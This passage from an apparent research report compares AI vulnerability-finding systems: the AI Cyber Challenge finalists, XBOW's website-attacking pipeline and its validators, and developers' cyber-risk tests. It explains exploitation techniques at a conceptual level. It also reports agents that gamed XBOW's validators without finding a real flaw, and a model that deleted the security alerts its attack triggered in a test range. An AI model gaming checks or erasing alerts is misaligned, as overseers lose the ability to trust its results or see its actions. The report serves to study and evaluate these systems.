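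| System (team) | Final score | Discovery, C | Discovery, Java | Spent on computing | Spent on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 392.8 | 52.6 | 27.0 | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 219.4 | 31.0 | 21.3 | $18,500 | $21,100 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 210.7 | 22.7 | 31.6 | $20,300 | $11,500 |
| FuzzingBrain (All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain) | 153.7 | 22.6 | 29.7 | $63,200 | $12,200 |
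| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 135.9 | 31.4 | 16.5 | $54,900 | $2,900 |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 105.0 | 49.1 | 21.1 | $38,700 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | $7,100 | $600 |

Atlantis is an ensemble of every technique its builders had that found something the others missed. The techniques run side by side and share inputs. Atlantis was the only system to use concolic execution, which runs a program and records the conditions that an input has to meet. It then solves those conditions to produce an input that takes a different path. Kim and colleagues planned to use about 1,500 processor cores for each whole-code challenge and 3,000 for each code change, which had half the time limit.

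Buttercup follows a fixed workflow. Its engineers divided the job into small, well-defined steps and used models only where ordinary tools fell short, expecting that mid-tier models would then be good enough. According to Trail of Bits (2025), Buttercup adds model-written test cases to two standard fuzzers, libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java. Trail of Bits has also released a version that runs on a laptop. Although the design limited the models' role, Buttercup spent more than half its money on them, a larger share than any other system.

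RoboDuck gives its agents far more freedom. The whole system is organized around a list of suspected bugs, which agents identify, filter, try to prove and patch. FuzzingBrain also relies heavily on models, but its structure is simple. It runs ordinary fuzzers in parallel with 23 independent strategies for prompting a model, each in its own script.

BugBuster takes nearly the opposite approach. It is a fuzzing system that uses conventional program analysis to concentrate the fuzzers on paths that lead to risky operations. It uses models to help the fuzzers with jobs such as writing seeds, but not to write a proof for a particular suspected flaw. It spent $1,100 on models, about 3% of its total spending.

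All the systems relied mainly on publicly available models. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, lists the three models each team used most, and all were commercial models of the time, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Team Atlanta also trained a small open model, but used it only to retrieve code for patching.

Carney puts the total cost at $359,000 and the cost of a successful task at about $152. A task here can be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a bundle, so each new flaw cost much more. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 each, but that total also covers patches and cases where several systems found the same flaw. Individual systems spent less per flaw, with RoboDuck and BugBuster each spending a little under $1,000 for every flaw they proved.

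### What fuzzing could find without models

Nearly every finalist built on plain parallel fuzzing, in which many copies of a fuzzer share useful inputs, with no models involved. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of fuzzing alone on the planted flaws three times and counted a flaw as solvable if any run triggered it. Plain fuzzing could solve 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java.

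Java programs rarely corrupt memory because the language checks every array access, so the planted Java flaws were mostly of other kinds. In a path traversal, for example, a file name in an archive makes the program write outside its intended folder. A fuzzer's random changes seldom produce such a name, and the program does not crash when they do, so the fuzzer needs a special sanitizer to detect the flaw.

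The figure of 34 is only a rough estimate of what fuzzing can do. The researchers ran the fuzzers only on harnesses that they knew could reach a flaw, whereas a contestant would have had to spread its effort over as many as 55 harnesses in one project. But longer runs, other fuzzers or better seeds might have found more flaws. The organisers had also deliberately made some flaws easy for fuzzers to find, to test patching. Years of fuzzing have usually removed the easy flaws from real projects in OSS-Fuzz, so fuzzers probably find a larger share of the planted flaws than they would of the flaws that remain in such projects.

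The finalists together found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing could not, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Every system except Lacrosse found between 7 and 16 of them. Of the 22, 15 were among the 30 flaws in challenges that supplied the changed code, where a model could focus its search on a few hundred lines. The other 7 were among the 33 flaws that could be anywhere in the code.

Many of the 22 required an input that a fuzzer is unlikely to assemble by chance. One needed a PDF with a particular kind of embedded form, and another needed data compressed in a format that the program unpacks first. A model can read the code that checks or decodes the input and write a script that produces input in the required form.

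This fits the explanation Zhang and colleagues prefer, that the models deserve most of the credit for the 22. They point out that nearly all the teams did better than plain fuzzing, though few improved their fuzzers without using models. Their clearest case is FuzzingBrain, which used only plain fuzzing and models yet found several flaws that plain fuzzing missed. But they did not rerun any system with its models switched off. The contest also did not include a minimal agent, so nobody knows how many of the 22 a model with just a shell would have found.

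BugBuster had the second-highest discovery score, 70.1 against 79.6 for Atlantis, the winner, with less than a twentieth of Atlantis's spending on models. In C it nearly matched Atlantis. Together with the fuzzing baseline, these results suggest that good fuzzing accounts for most of the discoveries in C, and that a few model-written seeds can add a good deal to it.

RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, which relied mainly on models, had the two highest discovery scores in Java, though in C they scored below every other system except Lacrosse. Breakdowns distort this comparison, because RoboDuck stopped scoring partway through the final and Atlantis failed on one large Java project. Still, the pattern is consistent with the baseline, since models contributed most where random mutation was least useful.

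Individual finalists also missed some flaws that plain fuzzing found, mostly for mundane reasons. One flaw in systemd, a core component of most Linux systems, crashes the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but several finalists ran it once and discarded a valid discovery. Detecting an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d required a different sanitizer from the usual one, and only Buttercup used it. Shadowsocks, a network proxy, had five separate overflows in the same function, which some systems mistook for a single flaw and reported only once.

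### Breakdowns, accuracy and patches

Atlantis's final score was nearly 80% higher than the runner-up's, but its discovery score was only 14% higher than BugBuster's. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in final scores to stability. The paper's lead authors belonged to Team Atlanta, so they have some stake in the question, but the organisers' logs support their account.

Buttercup and RoboDuck both kept up at first and then almost stopped scoring, probably because of Wireshark, a network analysis program of 4.9 million lines. Its compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system unless it deleted files it no longer needed. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory early on and never recovered. By then, the system had submitted more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw. BugBuster was second-best at discovery but lost most of its patch points to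 a bug in its submission code, so it finished sixth. Atlantis failed on all the challenges from the Java library POI but otherwise kept working throughout.

Only 32% of RoboDuck's patches and 62% of its proofs were correct, and the resulting 16.3-point penalty dropped it from just above Buttercup to just below, which gave Buttercup second place. A forecaster who treats the ranking as a measure of technical ability would therefore be misled about at least three of the seven systems.

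Spending on models follows the final ranking closely, with only RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain out of order. Most of the points came from patches and bundles, and models write the patches, so a system that kept running and patched more flaws would have spent more on models anyway. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that heavier use of models won the contest.

Patching also provides the study's closest comparison between the pipelines and a general-purpose agent. In a laboratory test, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, correctly fixed 33 of the 63 planted flaws. One of Atlantis's patching agents, run separately, fixed 31, and the two together fixed 36. During the contest, the seven systems fixed 43, including 16 that neither agent had managed, but they missed nine that at least one agent had fixed. Claude Code alone therefore fixed about three-quarters as many flaws as the seven systems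 combined, although it had an easier job because it did not have to find the flaws first or divide its time among dozens of challenges.

The pipelines' patches were wrong less often. Human reviewers rejected 38% of the Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check, compared with 16% of Atlantis's patches and 21% of Buttercup's. Some of the bad patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. No simple program can check that a repair is correct, although a validator can easily confirm a crash.

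### Real flaws, and three ways to count them

The systems could also score points for real flaws that nobody had planted, and eight challenges had no planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct real vulnerabilities in 10 projects, of which the systems patched 12. All seven finalists found at least one.

DARPA announced only 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java. The later count has ten in C and 15 in Java. The counts probably differ because DARPA published its figure before the organisers had finished checking the discoveries and reporting them to maintainers. Carney marked the figure on his slides with a note that more information would follow.

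A third figure comes from the people who did that checking. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 candidate issues, but that some did not qualify as security problems. For instance, POI's developers tell users to expect any kind of exception when the library processes a document, so they do not treat such a crash as a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found one issue, which the maintainers had not yet fixed. Other issues disappeared before anyone reported them because the projects had changed their code.

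Most of the real Java flaws made the program run out of memory or stack space, which can take a service offline but does not give an attacker control of it. A few of the C flaws were potentially more serious, including buffer overflows in curl and Wireshark. These discoveries show that all seven pipelines, built on commercial models from 2025, could find real flaws in established projects without human help. They do not show that any pipeline could build a working attack, because the contest required only a crash.

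### The open-sourced systems in 2026

The rules required the finalists to publish their systems, but most were hard for others to reuse because they depended on the competition's infrastructure. Team Atlanta's researchers responded with OSS-CRS, a framework that runs cyber reasoning systems on any project in OSS-Fuzz's format. It can run several systems together and limit how much each one spends. In 2026 it became a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body.

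Diecks reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP. The team's researchers also reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong despite passing every automatic test. Choosing among patches from several systems worked at least as well as using the best single system, but people still have to check the result.

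Other finalists also kept looking for vulnerabilities. FuzzingBrain's team reports 62 discoveries in 26 projects, and maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. BugBuster's team found 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components. According to Cybersecurity Dive, DARPA offered the teams up to $1.4 million in further prizes for work on important software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000.

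These totals may overlap. They also do not show what the 2025 systems could have done unaided, because the teams chose their own targets, had months to work on them and kept changing their software. Outside the contest, a system has to handle a wider range of inputs and write reports that a person can read. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system to examine the software inside medical devices, which usually comes without source code.

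When Anthropic announced in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly because of its ability to find vulnerabilities, several finalists were unimpressed. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". Others argued that their own tools were similarly effective and much cheaper. Theori has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells a version of its system, and the finalists did not back their claim with a test of both kinds of system on the same code.

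## Many agents and strict validation on live websites: XBOW

The AI Cyber Challenge finalists had the source code of every program they searched, and a crash was enough to prove a flaw. The start-up XBOW sells a system of the same name that performs penetration tests on running websites, which are authorised attacks that show owners where their systems are weak. The system can work without seeing a website's code. A successful attack seldom crashes a website, so XBOW needs other kinds of proof.

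In June 2025, XBOW reached first place in the US ranking of HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for a bounty. Two months later, XBOW reported that OpenAI's new model GPT-5 was much better at hacking inside XBOW's pipeline than OpenAI's own tests had suggested.

### From a list of companies to an attack

*The Road to Top 1* describes the software XBOW built to choose among hundreds of thousands of potential targets on HackerOne. Language models, with some manual help, read each company's rules about what outsiders may test. This did not always work, and one company that forbade automatic scanners expelled XBOW. The software then listed each company's web addresses and scored them on signs such as login forms, the number of reachable pages and whether a firewall was present. Large companies often run several copies of one site, so XBOW grouped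 the copies by comparing text and screenshots, to avoid finding the same flaw repeatedly.

*XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) describes a system in which a central coordinator directs the attack on a chosen site. The coordinator records what the system has learned, ranks the leads and assigns tasks. Agents that specialise in different classes of vulnerability examine the site repeatedly from different angles. They use tools that XBOW designed for language models, which have trouble operating the browsers and testing programs that human testers use.

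XBOW has published little more than this outline. David and Gervais (2025), in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, complain that XBOW's blog posts and sample prompts are not enough to reproduce its results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the coordinator or the specialised agents contribute. The company has said much more about its validators.

### Why a program checks the evidence

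An agent that can run commands can still be wrong when it checks its own findings. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, XBOW's researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt described an agent that made a quoting mistake in a command, read the password file on its own machine and mistook this for a successful attack (Dolan-Gavitt, in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*).

Even a model that judged well would raise mostly false alarms, because vulnerabilities are rare. Dolan-Gavitt compares the problem to a 99% accurate test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, where only about 1% of positive results are correct. His solution is to have the agent supply evidence that ordinary code can check. Some of XBOW's validators, however, use a language model.

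The check for SQL injection shows how this works. Suppose an online shop displays product 42 when a visitor opens an address ending in "id=42". The shop inserts the number into a database query for the product with that ID. If it inserts whatever the visitor typed, a visitor can send "42 AND SLEEP(5)" instead, and the database will wait five seconds before answering. Someone who can make the database wait can often make it reveal customers' data.

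An agent that reports such a flaw must provide two web requests, one that should make the database wait one second and one that should make it wait five. The validator sends both requests itself and measures the difference. If the shop is vulnerable, the second reply takes about four seconds longer. A shop that is merely slow will usually delay both replies by a similar amount. The agent's opinion doesn't affect the result, but the agent can adapt the attack to the shop, for example by matching an unusual input encoding, which a conventional scanner may not be able to do.

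Making a validator stricter reduces false alarms but can make it miss real flaws. For example, some flaws let visitors read files on the server. A lenient validator accepts a single request that returns the server's password file, but a page might contain text that merely resembles a password file. A strict validator requires a script that takes any file name and returns that file's contents. This test is much harder to pass by accident, but it rejects real flaws that expose only certain files.

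Models also found ways to pass a validator without finding a flaw. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. To test for this, XBOW's validator opens the agent's address in an automated browser and checks whether a particular message appears on the target site. An early version did not check how the address began, and an agent submitted one starting with "javascript:", which tells the browser to run the code that follows. The message appeared without the agent exploiting any flaw in the website. In another case, XBOW had switched off a browser protection that isolates websites from each other, and a model passed the check by rewriting the browser's history.

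To get evidence that is harder to fake, XBOW set up its own copies of open-source web applications and hid random strings where no visitor should be able to reach them. The applications came from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. XBOW then attacked each one 100 times for each of several classes of flaw. One target was the database system Apache Druid, which built a web address by joining pieces of text. An agent supplied a piece that began with "@" and the name of an internal server. Text before the "@" in a web address is treated as a user name, so Druid fetched the hidden string from the internal server and returned it. This flaw is now listed as CVE-2025-27888. By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities from this campaign and had about 650 more issues waiting. The hardest part to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them the reports.

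Planting secrets requires control of the target, which XBOW did not have on HackerOne. A validator also cannot always distinguish a flaw from a feature. For example, many home storage devices deliberately let their owners read every file through a web page. If a shop accepts the same voucher twice, only someone who knows the shop's intentions can say whether that is a mistake. Validators therefore affect which flaws XBOW reports, as well as how reliable its reports are. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, Casey Ellis, founder of Bugcrowd, a rival of HackerOne, said that the flaws such systems find vary widely in impact but are all fairly easy to test for and confirm with a program.

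### First place on HackerOne

XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by late June 2025. The table shows what had become of them and the points each outcome earns under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*. XBOW's categories add up to 1,044, and the shares are calculated from that total.

| Outcome | Reports | Share | Points per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 12% | 7 |
| Triaged (accepted but not yet fixed) | 303 | 29% | 7 |
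| Duplicate | 208 | 20% | usually 2 or 0 |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 | 20% | 0 |
| Not applicable | 36 | 3% | −5, or 0 if withdrawn |
| Awaiting review | 125 | 12% | none yet |
| New | 33 | 3% | none yet |

Companies had accepted 433 reports (41% of the total and 49% of those they had decided on). Most of the 303 triaged reports went to programmes that pay no bounties. The duplicates are also evidence of skill, because most of them probably describe real flaws, though other people had reported those flaws first. Counting duplicates as successes raises the share of decided reports from 49% to 72%.

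XBOW also wrote that the companies had confirmed every submission as a real security issue, but its own figures contradict this. The 209 informative reports are not necessarily technical errors. XBOW says many of them concerned kinds of flaw that the company's rules excluded. Even when a validator confirms how a site behaves, the owner decides whether that behaviour is a vulnerability worth fixing.

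The ranking rewards volume. An accepted report earns seven points even if it brings no money, and a bounty adds 10 to 50 more, depending on how it compares with the programme's usual payments. Eight accepted reports of minor flaws to unpaid programmes therefore earn 56 points, almost as many as one report that wins a top-class bounty. Reports marked "informative" lose no points. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that XBOW resembled the hackers who make a living from many small bugs, with a score of about 17, apparently for impact and out of 50. Companies had rated about a third of XBOW's submissions from the previous 90 days as high or critical, and most of the rest as medium.

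*Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups*, a 2026 essay by a former security researcher, is harsher. It points out that XBOW had earned less than $40,000 in bounties since opening its account in February 2024, well below what professional bounty hunters make. It also cites a colleague's finding that 90% of XBOW's score came from cross-site scripting, one of the easiest flaws to find automatically. The essayist is building a competing company, and the 90% figure is second-hand, but it fits the Docker Hub campaign, where about half of the reported flaws were cross-site scripting. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, confirmed that the system cost more to run than it had earned.

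Other objections to the ranking are weaker. The country ranking includes only hackers who choose to appear in it (HackerOne, *Leaderboards*), so strong American competitors may have been missing. But XBOW later took first place worldwide for the second quarter of 2025, according to its head of security (Waisman 2025, *XBOW on HackerOne*). It had also started without a stock of old reports that could still earn points. Some hackers thought it unfair to compare a company with individuals, and in August HackerOne began to rank the two separately (HackerOne, *Hacking in the Age of AI*).

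XBOW calls its discoveries fully automated, but people helped choose the targets, and its security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. De Moor put the false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw, so the reviewers probably had few plainly false findings to remove. They could also have held back trivial findings, and XBOW has not said how many findings they rejected.

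The choice of targets matters more for a forecast. XBOW has not said how many sites it attacked without success, so its record shows that the pipeline could find many flaws across very many sites, but not how likely it was to break into any particular one. XBOW did find at least one flaw in widely used software, a previously unknown vulnerability in GlobalProtect, a Palo Alto Networks product that lets employees connect to their company's network. The vulnerability affected more than 2,000 machines.

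### GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests and in XBOW

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a report on its safety tests, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). For the hacking tests, OpenAI gave its models a Linux machine with common attack tools and a scaffold for running commands. This was a minimal agent because nothing in the scaffold coordinated an attack.

One test used more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a system or solves a puzzle to obtain a hidden string. The reasoning version of GPT-5 did about as well as o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. In another test, the cyber range, models had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. GPT-5 solved none of the five scenarios unaided in 30 attempts at each. With a rough plan from the testers, it occasionally solved two of the easier ones. A smaller version of GPT-5 solved one scenario unaided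 in two of its 30 attempts. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 models fell short of its High threshold for cyber risk, but added that better scaffolding or elicitation could raise the scores substantially.

Eight days later, de Moor and Ziegler reported that putting GPT-5 into XBOW's pipeline raised the success rate on XBOW's internal benchmark from 55% to 79%. The 55% came from an alloy, XBOW's term for a mixture of models, in this case Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, which had been its best option until then. XBOW also repeated a short demonstration it had run on live HackerOne targets at Black Hat. With GPT-5, the same system broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

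GPT-5 was also more consistent. In a single run, it found 70% of the vulnerabilities that the alloy had found, while the alloy found only 23% of those that GPT-5 had found. Its median successful attack took 17 steps instead of 24. In tests for file-reading flaws, the false positive rate fell from 18% to zero. For cross-site scripting, however, the validator accepted some of GPT-5's false findings, so XBOW had to improve the validator for the new model.

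De Moor and Ziegler credit the platform with unlocking abilities that OpenAI's tests had missed. Their experiment can't establish this, because XBOW changed the model and kept the platform the same. The rise from 55% to 79% measures how much better GPT-5 did than the alloy on the same platform. To measure what the platform adds, XBOW would have had to give GPT-5 the same tasks with only a shell.

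The two companies' results are also hard to compare. OpenAI's challenges included cryptography and the analysis of compiled programs, and its cyber range required attacks across a network, whereas XBOW tested only websites. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, while XBOW compared GPT-5 with the alloy. XBOW mentions that o3 had not worked well in its system but gives no score.

OpenAI's choice of tests may explain part of the contrast. The same system card reports results from the security firm Pattern Labs, which tested GPT-5 for OpenAI without XBOW's pipeline. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and did better than o3. So testers who used other tasks and tried to get the model's best performance saw some of the improvement that XBOW noticed, even without its pipeline. XBOW also has a commercial reason to credit the pipeline, which is the product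 it sells. In March 2026, XBOW (2026) was still arguing that tests of general-purpose AI measure the wrong thing for hacking.

Earlier reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, made XBOW's system worse, even though they had done well in mathematics and logic. De Moor and Ziegler describe an agent built on DeepSeek's R1 that reasoned for many minutes before sending a single request to the website. It concluded that a flaw existed, decided where it probably was, and wrote an elaborate attack script in which every address was wrong. Finding a flaw in an unfamiliar website requires exploration, and a model can plan very little before it has seen how the site responds.

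Later models explored more. Sonnet 4 improved slightly when XBOW turned its reasoning on, and xAI's Grok 4 was the first model to make good use of reasoning. GPT-5 wrote long sequences of commands that gathered information and then, depending on the result, began the attack. These observations come from one company, which didn't publish scores for most of the models, but they suggest that a forecaster cannot assume a pipeline adds a fixed amount to every model's ability. A model that improves on general tests may do worse in a particular pipeline until its developers train it differently or the pipeline's builders adapt.

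### A minimal agent on XBOW's public tasks

An older set of tasks makes it possible to compare results with and without a pipeline. In 2024, XBOW paid security firms to write 104 small vulnerable websites, each with a hidden string that an attacker could reach only by exploiting the site's flaw. That August, XBOW announced that its system had solved 85% of them in 28 minutes. The best of five professional testers had also solved 85%, in 40 hours. XBOW later published the tasks, and other researchers began to use them.

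Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary's *Baselines Before Architecture* (July 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on all 104 tasks. The best was OpenAI's Codex, which has a shell but no security-specific planning. With GPT-5, it solved 70 tasks (67.3%) in each of two passes and 81 (77.9%) in at least one of them. MAPTA, David and Gervais's system for testing websites, had solved 80 (76.9%) with the same model. The researchers attribute the gap of 9.6 percentage points between MAPTA and a single Codex pass to MAPTA's architecture, but note that the budgets differed and that they did not run MAPTA themselves.

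This attribution is doubtful. MAPTA can divide work among several agents and has a separate agent for validation, but David and Gervais switched these parts off for the benchmark. A single agent worked with a shell and Python, and the hidden string served as the validator, so MAPTA was close to a minimal agent in this test. It ran GPT-5 at a high effort setting, whereas Codex ran it at medium effort and had to stop once it had spent $0.75 on a task. Both teams had also repaired about 40 of the websites, not necessarily in the same way. Chance also affected the results, since Codex solved 22 of the tasks in only one of its two passes.

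Differences between general-purpose agents were just as large. With the same model and spending limit, the coding agents OpenCode and Pi solved between 46 and 58 tasks per pass, at least 12 fewer than Codex. Adding security instructions to Codex's prompt lowered its scores to between 58 and 68. A developer who tests a model with only one minimal agent may therefore underestimate it, even if no pipeline would help.

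PentestGPT V2 is a better example of a pipeline. It has 38 tools, a structured memory and a method for searching through possible attacks. With GPT-5.2, it scored 85.0%, while Codex averaged 79.8%. Two passes of Codex together solved 88.5%, so running a minimal agent twice made up for the difference, though at a higher cost.

XBOW's own result from 2024 suggests a much larger advantage. Its system scored 85% a year before GPT-5 came out, and Codex could not match that in a single pass even with GPT-5.2. If newer models had seen the published tasks in training, this would have raised Codex's score, and the real gap would be larger than the measured one. But without a detailed account of XBOW's method and budget, nobody can tell how much of its score came from the pipeline's design and how much from a large number of attempts.

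Newer models closed the gap without security-specific tooling. Codex averaged 92.3% with GPT-5.5, 25 percentage points more than with GPT-5. Dhakal and colleagues allowed GPT-5.5 to spend more on each task, but it still solved 89 of the 104 tasks for $0.75 or less each. XBOW's pipeline also benefited from newer models. XBOW (2026) reported in April that GPT-5 missed 40% of the known flaws in a test, while GPT-5.5 missed 10%.

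## What tests of models with little scaffolding reported in the same period

While Big Sleep, XBOW and the AI Cyber Challenge finalists were reporting real vulnerabilities, AI developers were testing their models' hacking ability mostly by running them as minimal agents. OpenAI first treated a model as having a dangerous level of this ability on 5 February 2026, about 15 months after Google announced Big Sleep's discovery in SQLite. OpenAI's threshold requires much more than finding a flaw, and a model with no tools had found a zero-day in the Linux kernel by May 2025, so the 15-month gap does not measure how far pipelines were ahead of models alone.

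### Puzzles, websites and simulated networks

Developers relied heavily on capture-the-flag challenges. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues ran a typical test on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs. For each challenge, the model received a goal, a description of the environment and a shell in which it could issue up to 30 commands. It solved 6 of the 10 easiest challenges, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks about avoiding detection but only 6.25% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. It often got a command's options wrong or kept trying small variations of an idea that had already failed. The researchers judged that the model could not yet give attackers a breakthrough.

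By late 2025, OpenAI was using three tests, one of which was a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. The model gets credit for a challenge if any of 12 attempts succeeds, a scoring method called pass@12.

The second test, CVE-Bench, measures whether a model can break into real web applications with known flaws. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks. It told the model what an attack should achieve but did not describe the flaw or supply the source code, so the model had to probe each application from outside, as XBOW does. The score is the share of single attempts that succeed.

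The third test was the cyber range that OpenAI had used for GPT-5, with added scenarios. A model now passes a scenario if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

The same ability can get very different scores under these rules. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a 72% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts and an 81% chance in 16, but it would score 10% on a test like CVE-Bench. OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency, because an attacker who often fails is easier to notice and cannot attack many targets at once.

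OpenAI acknowledges that all three tests have serious limits. Capture-the-flag challenges follow a pre-scripted path. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws usually matter less to a major attack than flaws in an operating system. The simulated networks contain less clutter than real ones and have no defenders watching for intruders. None of the tests requires a model to search a large codebase for an unknown flaw, as Big Sleep and the finalists did. In November 2025, OpenAI was still developing tests of whether a model could discover advanced vulnerabilities.

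### OpenAI's High level

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) defines a model as having High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model can do this by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", so a system that finds flaws but cannot exploit them does not qualify.

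OpenAI studied past incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It matched one test to each skill. OpenAI considers doing very well on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as High.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks that OpenAI released on 18 November 2025, did much better than its predecessors. It passed six of the eight network scenarios for which OpenAI published a result, while GPT-5 had failed all four that it attempted. OpenAI still placed the model below its High threshold because its performance on CVE-Bench was not consistent enough. OpenAI's safety advisory group agreed but recommended harder tests. OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold soon.

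A month later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had the best capture-the-flag results so far, but OpenAI again found the model too inconsistent.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

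Two of the three scores had hardly changed since December. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the capture-the-flag challenges, and it scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87% for the earlier model. With three attempts at each of 34 tasks, the difference on CVE-Bench is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.2-Codex had failed this test and GPT-5.3-Codex passed it, and if OpenAI kept the same pass mark, those few successes account for the different results.

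The clear improvement was in the cyber range, where GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), up from 8 (53%) for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one of the new scenarios, a server runs a modified program. The model has to notice this, find a copy of the program elsewhere on the network, work out how it behaves and exploit it. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without being told the necessary memory addresses, which earlier models had needed from the testers. It also found weaknesses that the testers had not intended. In another scenario, it found a key in a log file and used it to delete the security alerts that its attack had set off.

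Outside testers did not see a similar jump. Irregular, the new name of Pattern Labs, tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI and compared it with two earlier models:

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The models did not all run in the same scaffold, so small differences mean little. But the results contain no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It also failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. The evidence for a sudden advance in February 2026 therefore comes mainly from one internal test of network attacks. The date of the High decision depended on OpenAI's caution as well as the model's ability.

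### Other developers' thresholds

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its critical capability levels as an early warning. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, reached the alert threshold for cyber risk, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Google's warning therefore came before OpenAI's decision, but it indicated a less serious risk.

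The two companies also define the risk differently. OpenAI's definition refers to what a model does. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind asks how far the model could reduce the cost of major attacks "if integrated into an AI system", which allows for a scaffold an attacker might add.

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview also came in 2026. By then, every member of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, had published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum concedes that thresholds for this risk are difficult to set and test. Since the companies don't share a threshold, when a model is found "dangerous" depends partly on which company makes the finding.

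### An early signal from Nginx

In late 2024, Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks (*AI Cyber Risk Benchmark*) tested six models on the altered version of the Nginx web server from the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal. They gave each model the files containing a planted flaw, the fuzzing harness code and the type of error the sanitizer should report. The model had to write an input that caused this error.

A program then ran the input. If the expected error did not appear, the model received the output, criticised its own attempt and tried again, up to eight attempts in total. The model could not run its own commands, so this setup is between a prompt-only model and a minimal agent, with a validator added.

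OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, triggered 11 of the 14 flaws. None of the other models triggered more than three. One flaw caused Nginx to mishandle TRACE requests, which are rarely used, when a header was too long. GPT-4o put a long header in an ordinary request, which did not reach the faulty code, while o1-preview correctly used a TRACE request. Each success with o1-preview cost about $2.80.

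The success rate of o1-preview was 78.6%, or 11 of the project's 14 flaws. One of the three failures is little evidence of the model's skill, because o1-preview repeatedly refused to help. The paper gives the rate as 64.71%, which is 11 divided by 17, because the organisers numbered the flaws up to 17 but skipped three numbers. The paper's conclusion gives 92.85%, which corresponds to 13 of 14 and seems to come from a later version of the test.

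These results show that, in the same months that Google announced Big Sleep's discovery, a model with very little scaffolding could already prove that many flaws existed. They do not show that it could find those flaws, because the researchers told it which files to read and what kind of error to cause, and had repaired every other planted flaw so that it would not pursue those instead.

### A kernel flaw found without tools

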